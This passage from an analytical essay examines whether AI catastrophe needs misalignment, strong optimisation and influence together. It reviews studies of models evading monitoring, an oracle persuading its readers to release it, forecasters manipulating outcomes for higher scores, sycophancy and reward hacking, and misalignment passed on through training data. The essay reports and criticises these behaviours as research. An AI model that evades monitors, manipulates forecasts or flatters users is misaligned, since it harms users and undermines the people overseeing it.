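Chin treats each factor as either present or absent when referring to the "complete elimination" of one of them. Bengio and colleagues treat their three factors as matters of degree, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise propose grades of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. If the factors come in degrees, we also need to know how they combine.

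One way to combine the three factors is to multiply them, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then ran each model through 400 simulated cases in which it could pursue a harmful objective. The product of the three scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often a model failed on average, and less strongly (0.57) across individual models and scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to its greater ability to evade monitoring.

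The result shows that separate tests can help predict failures in more complex simulations. It is weaker evidence that danger *requires* all three factors, because the researchers built every scenario from one aspect of each factor and counted a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and escaped detection. A high correlation also doesn't show that multiplying the scores is better than adding them. A more direct test would use models that score near zero on one factor and high on the others, in scenarios that weren't designed around the three factors.

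If the factors multiply, halving influence halves the danger, but doubling optimisation strength restores it. Alternatively, the smallest factor might set a limit on the danger that the others can't raise. Which is right probably depends on the kind of influence. An oracle that has to choose from a short list of answers can do no more harm than the worst answer allows, however well it searches. A chatbot that writes freely to its users can do more harm through the same channel if it becomes more persuasive. So the level of influence below which serious harm is impossible may be fixed for the oracle, but for the chatbot it depends on how strongly the system optimises.

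### Whether the factors are independent

Like Chin's barriers, the factors would protect us best if they were independent. If each had an independent 10% chance of being present, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But if a misaligned strong optimiser acquired influence half the time, the chance would rise to one in two hundred.

There are good reasons to expect influence to depend partly on optimisation. A strong optimiser can persuade people, find security flaws and earn money, all of which give it more ways to act. A passage by Carlsmith, quoted in the comments under his 2024 post, describes paying a contractor called Bob without giving him access to the company's bank account. If Bob were better at hacking, this precaution might fail without his employer noticing. Developers are also more likely to give tools to a more capable model, because it can make better use of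 them.

Optimisation and misalignment may also be linked. Huang and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason before answering with versions that don't. Reasoning made the models more capable and increased their scores for misaligned motives. The comparison covers only one family of models, so the effect may not occur in others.

A system won't necessarily seek influence just because influence would be useful to it. A critic quoted in the same comments notes that even toads would be better placed to achieve their goals if they had more power, but we don't conclude that toads are disposed to disempower humanity. Carlsmith replies that whether people pursue power depends on how easy it is to get. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. More opportunities will be that easy for a stronger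 optimiser, so stronger optimisers are probably more likely to seek influence.

Removing optimisation is therefore more reliable than removing influence, and Premise 3 is more doubtful for the sponge than for the dormant system, at least where the system would have to gain the missing factor by itself. A strong optimiser without influence may have both a reason to acquire some and the ability to work out how. A system that has influence but pursues nothing won't try to become an optimiser, although a developer or a user may still turn it into one.

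## Strong optimisers without direct influence

### The case for isolation

A strong optimiser does damage by finding outputs that lead to the results it is optimising for. It can't do this if all its possible outputs lead to the same results. Suppose that nothing a sealed computer could output would change the probability of any event outside it. A brilliant plan would then have the same effect on the outside world as a string of random characters. This argument holds whatever the system's aims are and however capable it becomes, whereas a filter or an inspector might fail against a sufficiently capable system.

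This argument is sound, but it covers only machines that nobody learns anything from. In practice, an isolated system can still act, but only through the people who read its output. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle aims to get out and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that searches well enough will find that answer and give it.

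The person who reads the system's answers is still a safeguard, because she can ignore an answer, ask a colleague about it, or switch the system off before the next question. But most objections to relying on her are about harm that happens while the system remains contained.

### Plans that people carry out

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, argued that a powerful AI could be a tool rather than an agent. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was criticising the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, for neglecting the distinction. The relevant part, which another user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It has no reason to trick a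 driver who prefers another road. Karnofsky contrasts two sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** work out which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and the main alternatives.
- **Agent:** work out the same action, then carry it out.

The tool and the agent share the same first step, so the tool can be as strong an optimiser as the agent. Karnofsky's tool has no wants, unlike a hostile AI that has been locked up, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people, though it might misunderstand a question. If more data would help, the tool could recommend collecting them, and people would decide whether to do so.

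Yudkowsky replied that the phrase "show the user" obscures a second problem. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. A program that makes complicated plans therefore needs a rule for choosing what to tell its user. If the rule favours explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, the program may pick an explanation that makes itself true. If the rule favours explanations that lead to good results, by some measure the programmers wrote down, a false explanation may score best. In both cases the program is optimising its effect on the user's thinking. Google Maps avoids the problem because a route is short enough to display in full.

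I think Karnofsky was right that programmers don't have to build the second step this way. The program could instead use a fixed template to print the best plan and its score. But users would then have to make sense of the plan without help, which is likely to be harder the more the plan improves on what people could have devised.

A plan can also be dangerous in itself, regardless of what the program that found it wants. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the LessWrong user Veedrac, argues this through a story about a language model that wants nothing, has no memory between runs and doesn't know what computer it is on. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would ask a language model for ideas, then for code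 to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

The model wrote the program because it had learned to give good answers, and a program that pursues a goal is a good answer to a question about how to achieve that goal. The model had no goal of becoming an agent. In one version of the story, the owner runs the program, which grows into many programs that improve one another, and everybody dies. In the other, the owner reads the code and decides not to run it. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that good answers may contain agents simply because agents are effective.

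The growth from a few lines of code to a catastrophe is fiction, and Veedrac allows that the program might just as well crash or place some unwanted orders, but the general point doesn't depend on how the story ends. A search that scores plans only by the number of paperclips ignores everything else about them. Suppose one plan in a million would produce more paperclips than any ordinary plan by doing something terrible. A search through a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A search through ten million will almost certainly find one and recommend it, because it scores best.

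People can read a plan before they follow it, however, which is a better defence against a system with no goals than against one that is trying to get its plan carried out. Veedrac concedes that the owner would have found it harder to refuse if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the code run. Checking works best where it is much easier than finding the answer. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, and a small program can verify a formal proof regardless of who wrote it.

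Human review works less well for an output such as a DNA sequence that is said to code for a cancer drug. Experts may be unable to tell from the sequence what the protein will do, so they have to test it, and a test shows only the effects that somebody thought to measure. One commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. Refusing every such plan would be safe, but would give up much of the reason for building the system. Requiring plans to be understandable only partly solves the problem, because the search may then favour plans that people merely think they understand. Review also gives no protection when a developer lets software run code written by a model before anyone has read it, as many now do.

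### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast seems safer than a plan because it doesn't recommend anything. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes:

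f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate only where f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts would be honest, and the bank's survival depends on which one the newspaper prints.

Now suppose the AI's designers reward it with the quadratic score, a standard way of paying forecasters for accuracy. If r is the probability that the AI gave to whatever in fact happened, its score is 2r − p² − (1 − p)². When a forecast can't affect the event, announcing one's true belief earns the highest expected score. In the bank example it does not:

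| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that maximises its forecasting score will announce that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, and it nearly always ruins a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10%. Requiring accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate and earn the same score.

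This is because these scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a predictor that can influence events therefore has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and dead humans are much more predictable than live ones. A predictor will not necessarily act on this incentive, since training on historical data gives it no practice at changing the future. But Hudson lists several ways the behaviour might still arise. A model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies might favour predictors whose forecasts come true, for whatever reason. Or a model trained only on historical data might continue to seek accuracy after deployment, when it knows that its forecasts have effects.

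The users could ask for a forecast for each decision they might take, and then choose the best decision. But this gives the predictor an incentive to lie. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so its expected score is −0.69 if it is honest. If it instead gives the better action only a 20% chance of success and is honest about the other, the users choose the worse action. The result of that action is easier to predict, so the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

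Hudson proposes using two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Making the world more predictable then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor's reward increases. Hudson proves that under this rule users can identify and take the action they most prefer. In a simple simulated environment, the rule also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for the questions people most want answered.

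### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke solve the problem differently, with what they call a *counterfactual oracle*. Most of the time people read the oracle's answer, but only after it has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is:

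R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no effect on F, so it gains nothing from manipulation, and its best strategy is to predict what F will be if nobody reads the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same design as a coin toss, in which heads cuts the link from the outcome to the reward and tails cuts the link from the answer to the outcome.

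Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read, because it predicted what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction.

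This is the first drawback of the design, though it is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true. A counterfactual oracle would tell a health ministry how bad an epidemic would be if the ministry got no warning. It would be less useful to an investor who wants to know a share's price after everyone has read the forecast.

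The other drawbacks are practical. The oracle learns only from unread answers, so if one answer in a hundred goes unread, it learns only from that one, and the users never see it. The automatic system also has to be able to mark the answer. For example, it can't reward a prediction about a new medical treatment unless somebody tries the treatment without having seen the prediction. The users also can't put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer goes unread, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model that the system uses for planning.

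A bigger limitation is that the design changes the oracle's incentives but not its goals, so it relies on the oracle having reward as its goal. If training happened to produce an oracle whose goal was to make the bank fail, a reward of zero would not stop it from announcing a run. The counterfactual oracle is therefore a good solution to self-fulfilling forecasts, but not to misalignment in general.

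*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to prevent such aims from forming. It builds on the safer design that Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. It can still work out the consequences of publishing a forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses among them by rules that people can inspect, so the newspaper's programmers could set it to choose a forecast of 10% over one of 90%.

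The paper also proves an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, and C is how much training could increase that share. The limit is reassuring only if both numbers are small, which the paper argues for but doesn't measure. The limit also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. If the proposal works, it will be because the predictor isn't optimising for outside goals, so its success would support removing that kind of optimisation rather than isolating a system that has such goals.

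### What chatbots do to their readers

An AI system can change people's political opinions with text alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimate that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

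The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because instructing a model to make up facts did not increase its persuasiveness.

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. After the debaters practised against the AI, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations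 for Save the Children.

When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This is some evidence that limiting how much a system can write makes it less persuasive, even when the limit is far looser than the 10 bits allowed to an oracle that picks from a list.

Chatbots also persuaded people in other studies, but the comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with AI moved opinion on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate, but the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which brief chats moved voters in three countries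 towards the candidate they liked less. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effect may not carry over to real campaigns.

None of these results involves a model pursuing its own aim. The researchers told the models what to argue for, and the same model would have argued the other side if asked. The experiments measure how much a strong optimiser with an aim could influence readers through text, and the effect per reader was moderate. Across hundreds of millions of readers, even a shift of a few points could decide an election. But the participants were paid, and most people don't volunteer for long political arguments with a chatbot.

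Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody asks them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on everyday topics, some with instructions to persuade and some without. Without those instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they examined contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The list of techniques includes appeals to logic, evidence and encouragement, so almost any helpful explanation would count. The users were simulated, so the study could not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Its results describe the models' style but provide very little evidence about whether the models were trying to achieve anything.

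Harm to users is a more direct challenge to the claim that a system without tools is safe. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures measure how many vulnerable people read the model's answers, not how many it harmed. Many would have been ill anyway, and some may have got help because of what the chatbot told them.

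Studies of ordinary users have the same problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a plausible mechanism for some of the harm, though. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues count it as a present-day example of misalignment and note that it can harm vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained on approval can learn to flatter users without having any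 aims concerning them, so sycophancy is misalignment in tendencies rather than aims. It does its damage entirely through text. This evidence refutes the simpler idea that a model is harmless as long as it can only talk, but it doesn't refute the claim about catastrophes, because no known case comes near Chin's threshold of several million deaths.

### Outputs as training data

A model's outputs can affect other models as well as human readers. Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can pass on traits that the text doesn't mention. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal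 about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

The method also worked for a more worrying trait, misalignment. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They again kept only its number lists, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The original model never did, and students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

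The explanation lies in how training works, and doesn't require a code hidden in the numbers. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that the teacher's have since moved by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs, on whatever inputs the student is about to see, respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is:

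d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any inputs tends to move the student towards the teacher and, to a first approximation, never moves it further away. The inputs can even be number lists unrelated to owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

Both the argument and the observed effect depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed students based on the same model but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by training on the outputs of an unrelated model. This isn't always convenient, because companies have good reasons to train new versions of a model on the outputs of older ones.

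Inspecting each output may therefore not be enough to isolate a system. Suppose a laboratory keeps a misaligned model off the internet, checks that its outputs are only numbers, and uses them to train a sibling model that customers use. The isolated model never acts, and may have no aim it would pursue if it could. Its tendencies still reach customers because the laboratory has copied them into the sibling model.

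### Harm inside the machine

An AI with no outgoing channel could still do harm by mistreating minds that exist only within its own computations, which Bostrom calls "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. His main example is an AI that simulates people in great detail to learn about human psychology from their reactions. If the simulated people are conscious, they may suffer, and the AI may delete them once it has the information it needs. It could run a vast number of these simulations on a sealed computer, where they would be harder for anyone to notice.

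This objection assumes that a computer program can be conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it runs on. Many philosophers of mind accept this, but others think consciousness depends on biology or on some physical property that digital computers lack. The objection also assumes that the AI would simulate people in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious. Novelists predict their characters' reactions without creating new people, and an AI might likewise predict people well enough with a rough model. The simulated minds would also have to suffer, unless deleting a mind is a harm in itself, and their suffering would have to matter morally as ours does.

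Nobody knows how likely these assumptions are to be true together. If they are, isolation alone does not make a strong optimiser safe, because its victims are simulated people inside the same computer. The sealed-computer argument still holds for everyone outside. Chin's definition of a catastrophe was evidently written with those people in mind, so whether mind crime counts against the three-factor claim depends on whether the definition also covers simulated people. A developer who takes this possibility seriously would have to limit what the system computes, for example by giving it less computing power or no detailed information about people.

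Some decision theorists also discuss *acausal* influence, in which one system's choice is linked to another's without any signal passing between them. Two copies of the same program will make the same choice in the same situation, so each might reason as though it were choosing for both. A commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested that many copies of a predictor could coordinate in this way to make one another's forecasts come true. The copies could still affect events only if someone read their forecasts. A completely sealed system could have acausal influence only if somebody outside predicted what it would choose and acted on the prediction. People can avoid this by not trying to guess what the system wants them to do.

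## Systems with influence that pursue nothing

A system that pursues nothing has no reason to seize resources, deceive anyone or resist being switched off, however much of the world it controls. These actions help an agent only as means to another goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, hides its plans because people who knew about them would interfere, and it resists being switched off because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

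Ordinary precautions are more reliable when a system pursues nothing. Suppose a hospital finds that its scan-reading model misses a certain kind of tumour, and sends the relevant scans to a doctor instead. A model with a fault but no goal keeps making the same error, which the doctor catches, whereas a model that aimed to leave patients undiagnosed might start missing other tumours. The faulty model also makes its error as often in tests as in use, provided the test scans resemble the real ones.

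The harm from a faulty system is roughly:

harm = number of copies × harm per copy per hour × hours until someone stops them

A hostile optimiser can try to increase the harm it causes by copying itself, finding more damaging actions and hiding what it does. A system that pursues nothing won't try any of this, which makes it safer, but people can still run many copies of it, let it take very damaging actions and leave it unchecked.

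In *Embedding safety in ML development*, Chin claims that a dormant AI "will probably not really be doing anything". This doesn't follow from its lack of an aim. A faulty classifier, for example, may label thousands of scans a day without steering towards any result. Chin's deactivated bomb is like a crashed program, which produces no output, but most of the aimless software people use is more like the classifier.

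### When doing nothing causes harm

Even a system that outputs nothing can cause harm if people rely on it. Suppose a program is driving a car along a mountain road and stops sending commands as the car enters a bend. The car goes straight and leaves the road, although the program wasn't trying to crash it.

Researchers who study side effects have had to define "doing nothing" precisely. They want an AI to complete its task without disrupting other things, so they subtract a penalty from its reward for the changes it causes. To measure those changes they need a *baseline*, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Their AI maximises:

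U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the world differs from the baseline, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. To make the baseline well defined, the proposal supposes that the signal that turns on the AI has a tiny chance of failing to arrive. The AI then compares the likely futures with and without the signal across millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. The proposal also assumes that an AI that was never turned on has very little impact.

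Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began. With this baseline, some agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removed the reason to interfere with the sushi. But some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have done without them.
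- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had acted normally until now and then done nothing for one step. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

The stepwise baseline fails in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The driving program would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. They suggest using "following the road" as the baseline instead, but say that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

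The car also shows why it matters when the inaction starts. If nobody had ever turned the program on, a person would be driving, or the car would be in a garage. If the program stops on a bend, nobody is driving. The difference between these outcomes measures how much people depend on the system:

dependence = value of the outcome if the system had never been installed − value of the outcome if it stops now

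People depend hardly at all on a program that plays Go, but very heavily on one that is driving a car at speed. They don't depend on a deactivated bomb either, since nobody needs it to go off. Chin's comparison therefore fits only systems that nobody relies on, but an AI often gains influence because people rely on it. Engineers can reduce dependence on the driving program by giving the car a simple backup that brakes and pulls over. A hospital can reduce its dependence on a model that reads scans by keeping enough doctors who can still read them, though this becomes harder to justify each year that the model works well.

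### Errors without aims

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty software that had no aim of losing money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm. Knight's staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a routine the firm had not used for years, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The routine was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but engineers had moved the code that counted the filled shares, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders.

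The firm lost about $10 million a minute. Its operators took 45 minutes to stop the software, even though it neither resisted them nor hid its trades. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. A cap on the total value of the software's orders would have prevented most of the loss, which supports Chin's advice to limit influence.

Knight's software was written by hand and had no tendencies acquired in training, so it was not misaligned in the sense used here. But it shows that software with enough influence can do great damage without steering towards it. The damage was still far below Chin's threshold for a catastrophe.

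*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that researchers have done little systematic study of how AI products fail. It cites Richardson's observation that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models based on handwritten rules of thumb. Such systems can affect many people's lives without optimising for anything. It also cites a study by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers often define AI by how human-like it is, and warned that this could draw attention away from more mundane problems. A list of dangers that starts from agency could also draw attention away from those problems.

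### The Hot Mess study

Researchers disagree about whether more capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into *bias*, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how widely individual results scatter around the average:

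error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from variance. Suppose a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and the code passes a test 24 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias squared and 0.16 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. If the code failed all 30 times, the error-incoherence would be 0.

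The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software (500 tasks, with 30 runs of each), and answered questions like whether they would accept being switched off. The researchers took at least 30 samples for nearly every measurement.

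Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

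The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 family did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest ones.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This experiment bears more directly on optimisation than the rest of the study, but the task was very simple and the models were tiny.

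In a survey first published in 2023, five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent, but with so few raters, this is weak evidence about anything beyond their opinions.

When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Larger reasoning budgets also helped slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, because it can't average the results of an action such as deleting a customer's files.

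In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about developers training a model to pursue a badly chosen goal, so they recommend relatively more research on this problem and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way its designers did not intend.

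If they are right, a deliberate takeover is less likely, but a system with no consistent wrong goal may still be unsafe. The people near the power plant are in danger even though a meltdown was never the AI's goal. The AI in the example is an unreliable optimiser with a good goal and a lot of influence. It isn't dormant, since it aims to run the plant.

### Criticism of the study

Error-incoherence tends to rise as a model gets better, even if its answers become more consistent. In the coding example with a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with the measure used for multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, whereas one that gives the same wrong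 answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

Graham and colleagues re-analysed answers from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 model families using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions. This result does not explain the finding about long reasoning, because the long and short attempts were about equally accurate.

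The questions themselves may instead explain that finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the answers to a question than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model was answering.

The word "incoherence" also suggests a stronger conclusion than the measure supports. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong user RobertM, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is random, but it makes so few errors that it could be extremely competent. One of the study's authors replied that this would still be a better situation, because any goal the model was not trained to pursue would differ between runs. This is reassuring if harm requires many runs to work together, but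 one run with enough influence could do the damage alone. The study's authors also conceded in the discussion that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and they revised the blog post.

Whether a system's errors are mostly bias or mostly variance does not establish whether it has a goal. Knight's software failed in the same way thousands of times, so its errors were almost entirely bias, but it wasn't pursuing losses. A classifier that mislabels every photograph of a certain breed of dog also errs consistently without pursuing anything. Conversely, an agent might pursue a harmful goal by a different method each time. The study used tasks with known right answers and acknowledges that this limits what it can conclude about hidden goals.

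### How agents go wrong on long tasks

Other studies also found that agents become unreliable during long tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that, across 11 families of frontier models, random variation led capable agents to drift away from the methods that usually worked. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, among agents that had failed a task, the quarter whose explanations contained the most reasoning contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for the quarter with the least. The correlation was only 0.04, so the amount of reasoning explains very little of the variation in contradictions.

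A mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined what happened after an agent's first mistake. In 69.5% of runs the agent never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% its reasoning never mentioned the error. The final result could still look correct. Language models made these judgements, so the figures are inexact, but they suggest that an error can stay hidden even when no system is trying to hide it.

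*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* gives three possible explanations for errors of this kind. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read at the start of a long task, it may never look for information that would have revealed the danger, or it may understand the situation and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the incoherence. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the agent then behaves correctly, but it doesn't report any such experiment. If the prediction is right, many erratic agents have good aims but lose track of their instructions, and a developer could fix some of them easily.

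The errors may also be less random than the word "accident" suggests. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested 14 competent systems that act without much deliberation, and recorded 53,382 cases in which a system got every fact right but chose the wrong action. Of these cases, 56% came from situations where at least seven systems made such an error, whereas only 16% would have if the errors had been spread by chance. All 14 systems failed in 141 situations. GPT-6.1, which deliberates first, chose correctly in 88% of the situations compared but in only 40% of those 141.

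Different models, like Chin's barriers, protect people best when they fail independently. If 14 hospitals each used a different model but the models shared a weakness, all 14 could give the wrong treatment to the same kind of patient. A shared fault can do widespread harm without any coordination between the systems, and it makes using models from several companies a weaker precaution than it seems.

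### Misaligned models without a stable aim
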